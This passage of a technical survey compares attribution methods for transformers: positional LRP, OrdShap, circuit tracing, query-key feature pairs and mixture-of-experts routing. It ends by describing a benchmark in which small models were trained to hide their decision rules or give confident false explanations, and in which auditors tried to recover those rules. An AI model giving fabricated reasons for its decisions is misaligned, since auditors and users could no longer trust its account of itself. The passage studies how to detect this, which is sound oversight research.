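Each token has one embedding and a separate positional part for each layer. With added encodings, position enters only once, and a single vector $P_i$ is enough. Its relevance follows from the basic LRP rule for a sum, applied to each entry of the vectors:

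$$R(P_i)=P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i+E_i+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If an entry of the word embedding is 3, the matching entry of the position vector is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 8, then position gets 2 and the word gets 6. If the position entry is −2 instead, position gets −16 and the word gets 24. When the two entries partly cancel, their scores can therefore be large and opposite in sign.

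For rotary models, Bakish and colleagues treat each rotation matrix as an input. They start from AttnLRP, the variant that sends relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. At the rotated query $\tilde q_i$ and key $\tilde k_i$, half of the relevance goes on to the unrotated vectors and half to the matrix $\Theta_{i,k}$ of position $i$ in layer $k$:

$$R(\Theta_{i,k})=\tfrac12R(\tilde q_i)+\tfrac12R(\tilde k_i)$$

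A token's final score is the sum of all positive relevance in its embedding and in its positional parts across the layers.

The first of three lemmas supporting the method is that when position encodings $P$ are added to input embeddings $E$, ignoring position loses some of the relevance. The relevance of the sum is $R(E)+R(P)$, so a heatmap of $R(E)$ alone omits $R(P)$. In DeiT, a family of image transformers, position accounted for 16.75% of the relevance in the Tiny model, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base.

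According to the second lemma, the rotary rule preserves total relevance if the standard rules do. On that assumption, the older rules also preserve the total in a rotary model, but they wrongly assign position's share to the tokens' queries and keys. The new method's final step doesn't preserve the total, because it discards negative relevance.

In the third lemma, existing LRP rules are unfaithful on a small positional task. The model has two tokens and one attention layer with ALiBi, an encoding that adds a term proportional to the distance between tokens to each attention score. The query, key and value weights are all zero, and every value is a constant bias $b$. The second position therefore attends to the first with weight 1 and itself with weight 0, and outputs $b$. Existing rules give both tokens a score of zero. One route back from the output ends at the bias, which the basic rule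 doesn't credit. The other ends at queries and keys with zero weights, because the rules treat the distance term as a constant.

The example has two weaknesses. Changing either token leaves the output at $b$, so zero is the right score for the tokens, and the attribution lacks an entry for position. The example also depends on having no softmax. With one, the head would average identical values and output $b$ whatever the distances, so position wouldn't matter either. A head that copies whichever token comes first would make the same point even with a softmax.

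### Other splits of the same network

Neither the split of the sum nor the split of the rotation is unique. Subtracting a constant vector $c$ from every token embedding and adding it to every position vector leaves each sum $E_i+P_i$ and the network's output on every text unchanged. In the entry with values 3 and 1, a shift of 2 changes them to 1 and 3, and position then receives 6 of the 8 units of relevance instead of 2. There is no reason for training to favor one of these versions, so a statement such as "position holds 22% of the relevance" partly reflects which version training happened to produce.

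A baseline made of real tokens and real positions removes this ambiguity. IG multiplies the average gradient by $E_i-E'_i$ and $P_i-P'_i$, and the constant drops out of both differences. But the analyst must still choose which position stands for "no position", and that choice also affects the scores.

For rotations, the equal split is a convention. If numbering starts at 0, the first token's rotation leaves its query and key unchanged, yet the rule still gives the rotation half of their relevance. Rotating only the key, by the difference between the two positions, would produce the same attention scores, but the positional relevance would be assigned to the keys.

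The rule that Bakish and colleagues give for ALiBi has a similar problem. It first gives the distance term its share of an attention score's relevance, then divides that share between the two position numbers $i$ and $j$ as if $i-j$ were an ordinary sum. For positions 2 and 1, the two numbers receive 2 and −1 times the share. For positions 102 and 101, they receive 102 and −101 times the share, although ALiBi treats both pairs identically. (The paper prints the second term without its minus sign, and the two parts then don't add up to the share.)

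### What the perturbation tests measured

A conventional split can still be useful if it leads to better explanations. Bakish and colleagues compared AttnLRP with their full method and with a variant that uses only positional relevance. On text, they added or removed tokens in order of relevance and measured the model's output by the area under the activation curve (higher is better) and by the squared error (lower is better). The table gives the errors from the test they call generation. The first three models classified IMDB film reviews after fine-tuning, and LLaMA-3 was not fine-tuned.

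| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, reviews | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| LLaMA-2 7B quantized, reviews | 11.35 | 10.73 | 10.14 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, reviews | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, multiple choice | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, next token | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The area under the activation curve improved less, from 0.779 to 0.796 for LLaMA-2 7B and from 0.559 to 0.562 for next-token prediction. On Tiny-LLaMA, the full method lowered the error by 39%. The 51.41% reduction that Bakish and colleagues credit to their method came from the position-only variant.

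The variant with position alone did about as well as AttnLRP, which Bakish and colleagues take as evidence that position carries much of the signal. For the LLaMA models, which all use rotary encoding, the result may instead reflect routing. The method assigns half of the relevance at every query and key to position, whether the head matched the two tokens by meaning or by distance. The "positional" heatmap is therefore largely a heatmap of routing, which may make it useful even where position doesn't matter.

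Film reviews are also poorly suited to testing for effects of position. In *OrdShap*, Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) reordered sentences in reviews from the same collection, and the output of a DistilBERT sentiment classifier hardly changed. LLaMA may depend more on order, but a test of position attributions should use a task where order matters.

Some of the gain may come from the positive-only sum. Without separate positional parts for each layer and the positive-only sum across them, the method did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures for LLaMA-2 7B. In the generation test, for instance, the area under the activation curve fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779.

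DeiT adds its position vectors at the input, so its results are more direct evidence about position. When Bakish and colleagues masked image patches from the least relevant upwards, the full method kept accuracy higher than AttnLRP did in all three models, by 3.97 points on average for the predicted class. When they masked from the most relevant downwards, AttnLRP was better in three of six comparisons. The full method's heatmaps also matched the outlines of objects slightly better, with pixel accuracy rising from 72.2% to 72.7% for Base, from 72.1% to 73.1% for Small and from 74.8% to 76.6% for Tiny. But a classifier can recognise a bird from its beak, so a heatmap that covers the whole bird isn't necessarily more faithful.

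None of these tests moved a token or a patch. Masking shows whether the content at a position matters, but it leaves the remaining items where they were.

### Moving the tokens

Hill and colleagues built their method around changing the positions of features. They argue that existing attributions assume a fixed order and so do not separate the effect of a feature's value from the effect of its position. In their toy example, someone draws items from a pile and keeps only those drawn after a bag. A hat is worth 3 and a pair of gloves 2, but an unmatched glove is worth nothing. The sequence hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove is worth 0, and every item's Shapley value is also 0. If the bag came first, the sequence would be worth 9.

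OrdShap computes a feature's Shapley value at each possible position, averaged over random orders of the other features. In the toy example, the hat's score rises from 0 in first place to 1.5 in last place, while the bag's score falls from 4.5 to 0. Hill and colleagues summarise each feature's scores with two numbers. The average over positions measures the importance of the feature's value, and the slope of a straight line fitted to these scores against position measures the importance of its position.

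The OrdShap paper tested its slopes on BERT models that predict death or a hospital stay of at least three days from a sequence of tests and drugs. The researchers moved the tokens with the largest scores towards the start or end of the record, depending on the score's sign, and measured the probability of the model's original prediction. With OrdShap's slopes, this probability generally held steady or rose. With scores from IG and the other standard methods, it stayed the same for one of the four hospital models and fell for the rest. IG isn't meant to show which way to move a token, so this result reflects a gap in what IG measures rather than an error in its scores.

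KernelSHAP, a standard approximation of Shapley values, gave a high score to a bedside glucose test in one patient's record. OrdShap attributed most of that score to timing, because the same test predicted a longer stay when it appeared later in the record. A doctor reading the KernelSHAP score would probably have drawn a conclusion about the test itself.

OrdShap has to sample orders because a sequence of $d$ features has $d!$ of them, and each sample takes a run of the model. Many of these orders are unrealistic, such as one that puts a drug before the test that led to its prescription. Even the score for a feature's original position averages over shuffled orders of the other features, so it doesn't explain the one order that occurred.

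### Average influence by position

Gradients do well at measuring how much the tokens at each position in a prompt influence the next word on average. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, some with ALiBi and some with rotary encoding. For each token, they took the length of the gradient of the predicted word's probability with respect to the token's embedding. They averaged these lengths at each position over 1,000 prompts of 256 tokens and scaled the averages to sum to 1. The resulting profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at the start and end than in the middle.

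Because saturation could distort such a profile, they repeated the measurement without gradients. They set one embedding at a time to zero, left the positions unchanged, and recorded the change in the predicted word's logit. They then calculated how far influence would have to move along the prompt to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the prompt's length. The mean distance was 0.06, about 15 positions, and ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 across the ten models. For comparison, a theoretical profile that ignores the connections around each attention layer was 0.64 away from the profile measured by zeroing embeddings.

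This is good evidence that gradients describe position bias across a body of text, but weak evidence about any single prompt, because Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged before they compared. Suppose one token decides the answer in each of 256 prompts, at a different position each time. Blanking the decisive token changes the logit by 10, and blanking any other token changes it by 1. A saturated head gives the decisive token a gradient of 0, and every other token has a gradient of 1. The average per position is then about 1.04 for blanking and 0.996 for gradients. Both profiles are flat, and the distance between them after scaling is 0, even though the gradient ranks the decisive token last in every prompt.

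Averaging across prompts could obscure even a systematic miss. If the decisive token were third in every prompt and the attributions missed it, the distance between the two profiles would be only about 0.02, because a single position holds less than 4% of the total influence. A comparison within each prompt would detect both kinds of miss.

Both measures capture how much the token at a position matters, but not what would happen if the same token were at a different position.

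### Outputs that name a place

Position should matter most when a model's output is a location, such as a span of text, a line number or a point on a screen. There are few tests of attributions for such outputs. Most involve text spans or object detectors' bounding boxes, and none seem to involve line numbers.

A span model gives each token one logit as the start of the answer and another as the end. The code in Captum's tutorial attributes the highest start logit, whichever token it belongs to. That token can change between the padding baseline and the real text, in which case the scores would add up to the difference between two different tokens' logits. Fixing the token before computing integrated gradients avoids this.

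Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, tested whether attributions predict how a QA model responds to edits to its text. In one test, they added misleading sentences to passages and used IG's scores on the original passage to predict whether the model would resist all of the attacks. These predictions were correct in 61.6% of 276 cases, compared with 52.1% for always guessing the more common outcome. Their own method reached 70.0%. It applies IG to the attention weights of one layer at a time, so it scores links between tokens and avoids differentiating through that layer's softmax.

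Ye and colleagues also reordered the paragraphs, and the model's answer often changed. They suspect that the model had learned to expect the answer in the first paragraph, and they say that current attribution methods cannot reveal such a bias. They give no figures for this experiment, but it is the most direct observation of the problem in a span model, because the words stayed the same.

Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, studied answer spans without changing the input order. They computed attributions only for the start of each answer and checked whether the words that should matter scored higher than others. For comparison questions, IG passed this check in 33.8% of cases with the large RoBERTa model and in 86.3% with a small BERT model. Occlusion showed the opposite trend, with 67.0% and 16.3%. Because the two methods disagree so much, it's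 hard to tell from either one how the model finds a span.

Results are somewhat better for *extractive* answers, which copy words from a passage. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that an attention-based attribution can pick the right passage even when the answer word occurs in several places. The paper tested this by removing the attributed text and measuring how much the answer's log probability changed.

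Gradients suit object detectors better because the four coordinates of a box are continuous numbers. *DExT* (2022) differentiates each coordinate with respect to the image, and *ODSmoothGrad* (2023) does much the same for two common detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. In *ODAM* (2023), the heatmaps for box coordinates tend to highlight the extremes of an object, where its edges are. Users in that study preferred heatmaps that keep only positive gradients. Their preference shows which heatmaps make sense to people, but those heatmaps may not be faithful. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) avoids gradients by running the detector on altered images and scoring each result on both the location and the class of the object.

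Models that operate a computer often write a click as text, such as x=0.123, y=0.234 (*GUI-Actor*, 2025). This turns a continuous quantity into a series of choices between digits. On a screen 1,000 pixels wide, changing the first decimal of x from 1 to 2 moves the click by 100 pixels, while changing the third from 3 to 4 moves it by one. The logits of the digits don't reflect this difference. Correctness also changes abruptly with position, since *SafeGround* (2026) counts a click as correct only if it falls inside the target region. *SafeGround* also notes that current models of this type give no confidence estimate with their coordinates. Instead of generating digits, *GUI-Actor* has a special marker token attend to patches of the screenshot, which gives an analyst attention scores to differentiate.

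Line numbers would make a cleaner test than any of these. Suppose a model reports a bug on line 7 of a program. Inserting a blank line at the top should change the answer to 8, although it adds no content. Masking the blank line keeps every later line in place, so the answer should stay at 8 and the blank line would look unimportant. Deleting it moves the rest of the program up and changes the answer back to 7. An attribution that accounts for position would have to assign credit to the blank line.

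## Tools and models in which the choice has no gradient path

A saturated softmax still passes back a small gradient, but in two common settings the backward pass leaves out the choice entirely. Interpretability tools often hold attention weights fixed because this makes attributions easy to add up. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many expert subnetworks, pick the experts with a top-$k$ step whose derivative is zero.

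### Why circuit tracing freezes attention

Circuit tracing produces a graph of the steps a language model takes to produce one token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed it at Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). They first train a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "say a word that starts with D". They then fix the attention weights and the layer normalisation divisors at their values on the given prompt, and add correction terms so that every activation matches the original model.

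Everything between one feature and the next is now linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to it, with the frozen parts treated as constants. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input.

Freezing the attention weights helps because a head's output can then be divided exactly among positions. For example, if the weights are fixed at 0.9 and 0.1 and the values are 5 and 2, the output is 4.7, of which 4.5 comes from the first position and 0.2 from the second. This division also correctly predicts the result of any change to the values. If the weights can change, a change at the first position affects the output through both its value and its key. The output then contains a product of the two effects, and there is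 no unique way to divide a product between them.

The LRP variants that freeze attention do so for the same reason. Edin and colleagues warn that this discards potentially crucial information. *Circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool, also detaches attention from the backward pass. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the resulting direct effects are exact but leave out any effect a feature has on attention patterns.

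### What the graph leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs account for the information that moves between tokens, "but not why the model moved that information". They chose case studies in which attention was not central, and report that on many other prompts this omission made the graphs essentially useless.

One such prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", which is correct but uninformative. The model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it, and no edge in the graph represents this.

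The graph leaves out even more for a multiple-choice question. Asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the tokens after "(B)" but omits the key step of how the model identified 1945 as correct.

The omission can also make a word look unimportant. When the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where heads attend. If so, its low score is a false negative, and adding integration points would not correct it because the tool removed the path before computing any derivatives.

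The graphs predict the effects they cover fairly well. Across pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature.

Newer tools keep the same design. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes attention in a model that reads images and text. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) do the same in *DifFRACT* for FLUX.1, which generates images from text, and they too say their graphs can't explain why the model attends where it does.

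Their graphs still led to useful interventions. FLUX.1 tends to draw a red stop sign even when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the feature for red and three associated features from its graph, then generated the image without holding attention fixed. Across eight such prompts, the share of images with the requested colour rose from 36.2% to 82.1%. Choosing the three features by how often they were active together with the red feature, instead of from the graph, did about as well, at 76.7%, but destroyed the object in 21.7% of images, compared with 13.8% for the graph's features.

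### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing part to the graphs. Their method stops at the attention score, before the softmax, where the arithmetic is simple enough to split exactly:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors at each layer. It rewrites the vector at each position as a sum of active features, a constant bias and an error term.
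2. Combine the head's query and key matrices into one matrix, $W_{QK}$. Apart from a constant factor, the score is $x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the vectors at the query and key positions.
3. Replace both vectors with their sums and multiply out:

$$s=\sum_i\sum_j a_i b_j\,u_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j+\text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

4. Sort the terms by size. Each one pairs a query-side feature, with activation $a_i$ and direction $u_i$, with a key-side feature, with activation $b_j$ and direction $v_j$.

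Suppose the query position has the features "a name comes next" at 2 and "aunt" at 1, and the key position has "first name" at 3 and "name of an aunt" at 2. If the head's matrix gives the pair "a name comes next" and "first name" a strength of 0.5, the pair "aunt" and "name of an aunt" a strength of 2, and the other pairs 0, the score is

$$2\times3\times0.5+1\times2\times2=7$$

Without "name of an aunt", the head's score for the name falls from 7 to 3. If the only rival position scores 5, the head's weight on the name drops from 0.88 to 0.12. Splitting the score this way is equally informative when the softmax is saturated, because the split doesn't use the softmax's derivative.

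An analyst also needs to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues use each head's attention weight and its value and output matrices to calculate how much of each edge in the graph the head carries. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so the researchers place features at every layer. No edge then runs through a chain of heads, although several heads in the same layer can still share an edge. The drawback is that edges through an MLP are no longer linear.

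On the Aunt Sally prompt, the method finds two steps. At the first "Sally", heads match a query-side feature for first names with a key-side feature for titles that precede names, and so mark the name as an aunt's. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of the important heads, leaving the values unchanged. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

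This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze attention in the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that without the freezing, later heads start attending to the name and compensate for the loss.

In another example, the model computes its answer through the routing itself. It answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Fairly similar features on "banana" feed both answers, so a graph with frozen attention doesn't show why they differ. Different heads carry those features in each case, because some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it doesn't. Replacing some of the "yellow" signal in the queries with "red" moved attention from the first group of heads to the second and flipped the answer to "No".

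### What the pairs still miss

The method explains a single score, but the attention weight depends on all the scores. In the example above, a key with a score of 7 gets more attention than a rival at 5 but would get less than one at 9. Some large terms also have no effect on the weight. If a query-side feature interacts with the bias that every key shares, it adds the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels it. The method of Kamath and colleagues can list the terms at every position, including the negative ones, but someone has to search them by hand to find why a head didn't attend to a rival. The tracing method of Franco and colleagues deals with competition more directly, because it attributes the attention weight itself.

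Position is another gap, because rotary encoding makes the matrix between query and key change with the distance between tokens, so part of the attention score comes from information that no feature contains. If a text mentioned two aunts, the model should probably attend to the more recent one, and Kamath and colleagues leave open how it would do that.

Error terms can also hide where a feature comes from. For the question about World War II, the method shows heads attending to a "correct answer" feature near option B, and moving that feature to another option changes the model's answer. But the inputs from other tokens are mostly error terms, so it is unclear how the model computes the feature. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), which splits attention scores into components found by a different method, also measures how much of each score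 its components leave unexplained.

Finally, with about 100 active features at each position, a single head has about 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions it compares.

### The derivatives of a mixture-of-experts layer

In a mixture-of-experts model, no analyst has to freeze anything for the choice to drop out. A small network called the router gives each of $N$ experts a score $r_i$ for the current token. The layer runs only the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs $f_i(x)$, weighted by gates $g_i$:

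$$y=\sum_{i\in S}g_i\,f_i(x)$$

*ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) splits the derivative of $y$ with respect to a score into two parts, one for how the gates change while $S$ stays fixed and one for how $S$ changes. Standard training drops the second part. This introduces no error away from ties, because the second part is zero there, as in the lookup.

The rest depends on how the model normalises the gates. Some models apply a softmax to all $N$ scores and use the results directly. Others divide by the total for the selected experts, so that the gates sum to 1, as *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) sets out. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, derive the derivatives for gates normalised over the selected experts, and the other column follows from the softmax derivative:

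| Derivative of $y$ with respect to | Gates normalised over selected experts | Gates normalised over all experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a selected expert $j$ | $g_j(f_j-y)$ | $g_j(f_j-y)$ |
| Score of an unselected expert $j$ | 0 | $-g_j\,y$ |
| Weights inside an unselected expert | 0 | 0 |

(For an unselected expert, $g_j$ is the share that the softmax over all experts gives it, although the layer doesn't use it.)

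The nonzero entry for an unselected expert measures only how raising the expert's score takes weight away from the selected ones and shrinks the output. The expert's own output $f_j$ doesn't appear in it, so it contains no information about what the expert would contribute. *Cross-Entropy Guided Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction when it says that unselected scores may receive gradients where the normalisation permits.

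If $k=1$ and the model normalises over the selected experts, the single gate is always 1 and $y=f_j$. The derivative of $y$ is then zero even with respect to the selected expert's score, and the scores affect $y$ only by determining which expert is used.

These derivatives are for one token at one layer, and an expert that receives no gradient at one token can receive one at another. The token's own vector $x$ always gets a gradient through the selected experts and their gates, so attributions to words look normal. But they leave out the input's effect on which experts are selected, just as the derivative of the bank fee leaves out the input's effect on which rule applies.

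### An expert that trails by 0.01

Take three experts with scores of 2.00, 1.50 and 1.49 and outputs of 4, 2 and 10. The layer selects the top two, so the third expert misses selection by 0.01. A nudge of 0.02 to its score puts it ahead of the second:

| | Gates normalised over selected experts | Gates normalised over all experts |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the nudge | 3.24 | 2.36 |
| Derivative for the third score | 0 | −0.64 |
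| Linear estimate of the change | 0 | −0.013 |
| Actual change | +3.03 | +2.20 |

With gates normalised over the selected experts, the gradient misses the change completely. With the other normalisation, it has the wrong sign. Integrated gradients (IG) along the nudge does little better. In the first case it returns about 0.014, because it includes the gradient that the third expert receives after it is selected but not the jump of 3.02 when the experts swap.

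*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes straight-through routing, which gives every expert a gradient. With this method, the third score has a derivative of 1.34 in the example with gates normalised over all experts. The derivative has the right sign, but the estimated effect of the nudge is 0.027 instead of 2.20. Calculating the derivative also requires the third expert's output, which the model never computed.

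Very small numerical differences can decide such near-ties. Jin and colleagues study reinforcement learning systems that generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. Even with identical weights, the two programs can send the same token to different experts. An analyst who recomputes a model's answer in different software to get gradients may therefore be explaining experts that did not produce the original answer.

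### Changing the experts and comparing with gradients

Some experiments on routing don't test gradient attributions. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) disabled one attention head and found that the average gate probability of the top four experts fell by 54%, while a measure of how highly the model ranked the right answer fell by 29%. Forcing one expert on brought that measure back to 85% of its original value. The paper also used integrated gradients to trace expert activations back to heads, but reports only that 28% of the attribution led to specific heads, a figure that can't be checked against the interventions.

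Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested how much of the output change IG accounts for in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. Over 60 questions, the typical gap between the summed scores and the change in output was 56% of that change with 20 points on the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Adding points didn't reliably shrink the gap, as one would expect if the path crosses jumps. Nguyen then fixed the experts to those the model had selected for the real input and let only the gates vary. The gap fell to 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200. But near the baseline, the fixed model runs experts that the real one would not have chosen.

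The scores were still useful for ranking tokens. When Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their IG score, that order beat random orders for 91% of the explained tokens, and it did so for 78% when tokens were inserted instead. The size of the gap barely predicted how well the ranking did.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*. They studied Qwen3.6, which uses 8 of 256 experts in each layer, and Gemma4, which uses 8 of 128. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, they replaced one active expert with an inactive one in each of two or three layers. They then measured the change in the gap between the correct answer's score and that of its strongest competitor. The replacements were always made within the same three layers of each model. When only two of these were changed, the third kept its original experts,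 while expert selection in all other layers was free to change.

For the gradient estimates, they blended gradually from the old expert's output to the new one's and took derivatives along that path. This is generous to gradients, since the estimate starts from the replacement's actual output. The derivative of the router score for an inactive expert would have contained nothing about it. The table gives average errors over 32 combinations of replacements for each of 24 questions:

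| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the measured effect | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Error of attribution patching | 0.069 | 0.174 |
| Error of the five-step second-order correction | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Error of the same correction with later experts fixed | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

Fixing the later layers' choice of experts, while letting their gates vary, removed over 98% of the error in both models. Using 20 steps instead of 5 in the original setting barely changed the error. Derivatives along the blended path miss the jumps that occur when a later layer swaps experts. At least one later layer changed its experts in 91.5% of the combinations for Qwen3.6 and 83.5% for Gemma4.

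With the later experts fixed, the average effect size was still 91% of its original value in Qwen3.6 and 93% in Gemma4. These averages understate the influence of later routing, which made some effects larger and others smaller. For the same replacement, the effects with free and fixed routing differed by 0.058 on average in Qwen3.6, more than half the size of a typical effect, and by 0.123 in Gemma4, almost a third.

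The errors also changed which replacements looked important. Attribution patching found 54% of the five most influential combinations in Qwen3.6 and 63% in Gemma4, compared with 16% for random picks. The five-step correction raised these figures to 63% and 78%.

Xu and colleagues' own method found 79% and 83%, and it reduced the error to 0.030 and 0.072. Like the query-key fix for attention, it runs the actual selection step and linearises the rest. It records the outputs of candidate experts, including unselected ones, and estimates how a replacement would shift the router scores in each later layer. It then applies the real top-$k$ rule to the shifted scores and repeats the calculation with the experts held fixed. Finally, it adds the difference between the two results to a second-order estimate.

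The method is currently slower than running the model with each replacement. On Qwen3.6, it takes over 110 seconds per question for the 32 combinations, while running the model with each replacement takes 2.3 seconds in total. The method's advantage depends on numerical precision. The main results use 32-bit arithmetic. In earlier measurements with a 16-bit format, it reduced the error of the five-step correction by only 6% on Qwen3.6 and 14% on Gemma4, compared with 60% and 47% for the same questions at 32 bits.

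## What the evidence means for auditing a model

An auditor needs to know which inputs and internal parts determine a model's decisions, and often can't trust the model's own explanation of them. Missing a cause is an especially serious error because nobody then investigates it.

### Predicting decisions that follow a hidden rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to follow hidden rules and measured how well an automated auditor could predict their decisions. Each model is a version of Gemma-2-2B that reads a description with ten named fields and answers yes or no. The descriptions concern buying a car, choosing a film or judging whether a request violates a policy. Five fields take one of two values, such as logging on or off, and five are whole numbers, such as a risk estimate from 0 to 100. Each rule is a decision tree that tests one to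 four of the fields. In one example, the answer is yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70.

A third of the models learned to give the true reasons after their answer, another third learned only to answer, and the rest learned to give confident reasons based on a different rule, which shares no fields with the real one.

The auditor consists of two language models. GPT-5.1 sees ten descriptions with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and writes down a rule. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other descriptions. For plain gradients, the tool takes the derivative of the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit with respect to each token's embedding, then adds up the lengths of these derivatives over the tokens in each field. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

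| Extra information for the auditor | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens (intermediate activations decoded into words) | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
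| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

When explanations were absent or false, gradients and RelP added between 2.6 and 4.7 points. The other internal methods gave no reliable benefit. True explanations helped more than any tool. The auditors with tools never saw the explanations, so the benchmark doesn't show whether gradients would add anything to a true explanation.

These gains are modest, and each accuracy has a 90% confidence interval of about ±2 points. The gain from RelP was larger, about 10 points, when the auditor had three examples instead of ten. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent try 78 versions of the auditor over about 25 hours, including some that used attention weights. The best version beat RelP by only 1 to 2 points, and the agent found no new source of information inside the models.

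A baseline that doesn't use the model's internals did nearly as well as RelP. It generates random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and combines their votes. Zhong and colleagues report that its accuracy was 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, compared with 79.7% and 78.7% for RelP. The baseline has an advantage because the rule is a tree and it considers only trees. Still, a better reasoner might have extracted from the examples some of the information that gradients added.

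Gradients helped more clearly with finding the right fields. The F1 score, which penalises wrong and missing fields, was 61.6% without explanations, 73.6% with gradients and 78.4% with RelP. The voting trees reached 68.0%. RelP also usually scored a field higher in models whose rule used it than in models whose rule didn't. The probability of this was on average 0.90 for RelP, 0.85 for gradients and about 0.5, or chance, for sparse autoencoder features.

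Even with RelP, the best tool, the auditor missed many relevant fields when the rules were complicated. It named every relevant field for one-field rules but only 46% of them for four-field rules. Of the fields it named for four-field rules, 81% were correct, so it omitted relevant fields much more often than it named irrelevant ones.

### How relevance patching works

RelP is attribution patching with a different backward pass. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, multiply the difference between a part's two activations by a coefficient $\rho_n$ instead of the gradient:

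$$\hat c(n)=\big(n(x^{\text{patch}})-n(x^{\text{original}})\big)^{\top}\rho_n$$

The coefficient comes from the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes as computing the gradient through a replacement model with the same forward pass as the original but a modified backward pass. This takes as much compute as attribution patching. The backward pass freezes attention. Like GIM, it also treats the divisor in layer normalisation as constant and halves the gradient where an MLP multiplies two signals that come from the same input. Finally, it replaces the slope of an activation function with the ratio of the function's output to its input.

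The ratio of an activation function's output to its input helps where the function is flat. At an input of −0.75, GELU, a common activation function, has an output of −0.170 and a slope of only 0.0008. If the input moves to 0, the output rises by 0.170, but the slope predicts a rise of 0.0006. The ratio is 0.227, which predicts the correct rise of 0.227 × 0.75 = 0.170. The ratio is exact only for a move to zero. If the input moves to 0.75 instead, the output rises by 0.75, but the ratio predicts 0.34.

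Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to complete a sentence with the right name. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage over attribution patching was smaller for attention outputs.

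RelP can't find missed queries and keys because it freezes attention, which gives them no credit. It was still the best method in *Pando*, even though it leaves out routing. One likely reason is that the two changes it shares with GIM contributed most in Edin and colleagues' ablation test. Circuit tracing also freezes attention, so freezing alone can't explain why it failed where RelP succeeded. The length of circuit tracing's output may be part of the explanation, since the auditor received traces of up to about 200,000 tokens.

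RelP didn't always beat plain gradients. When Zhong and colleagues trained car-buying models on lists of field names and values instead of prose, gradients reached 77.9% and RelP 76.8%, compared with 71.6% without a tool.

### Do the hidden rules involve hard selection?

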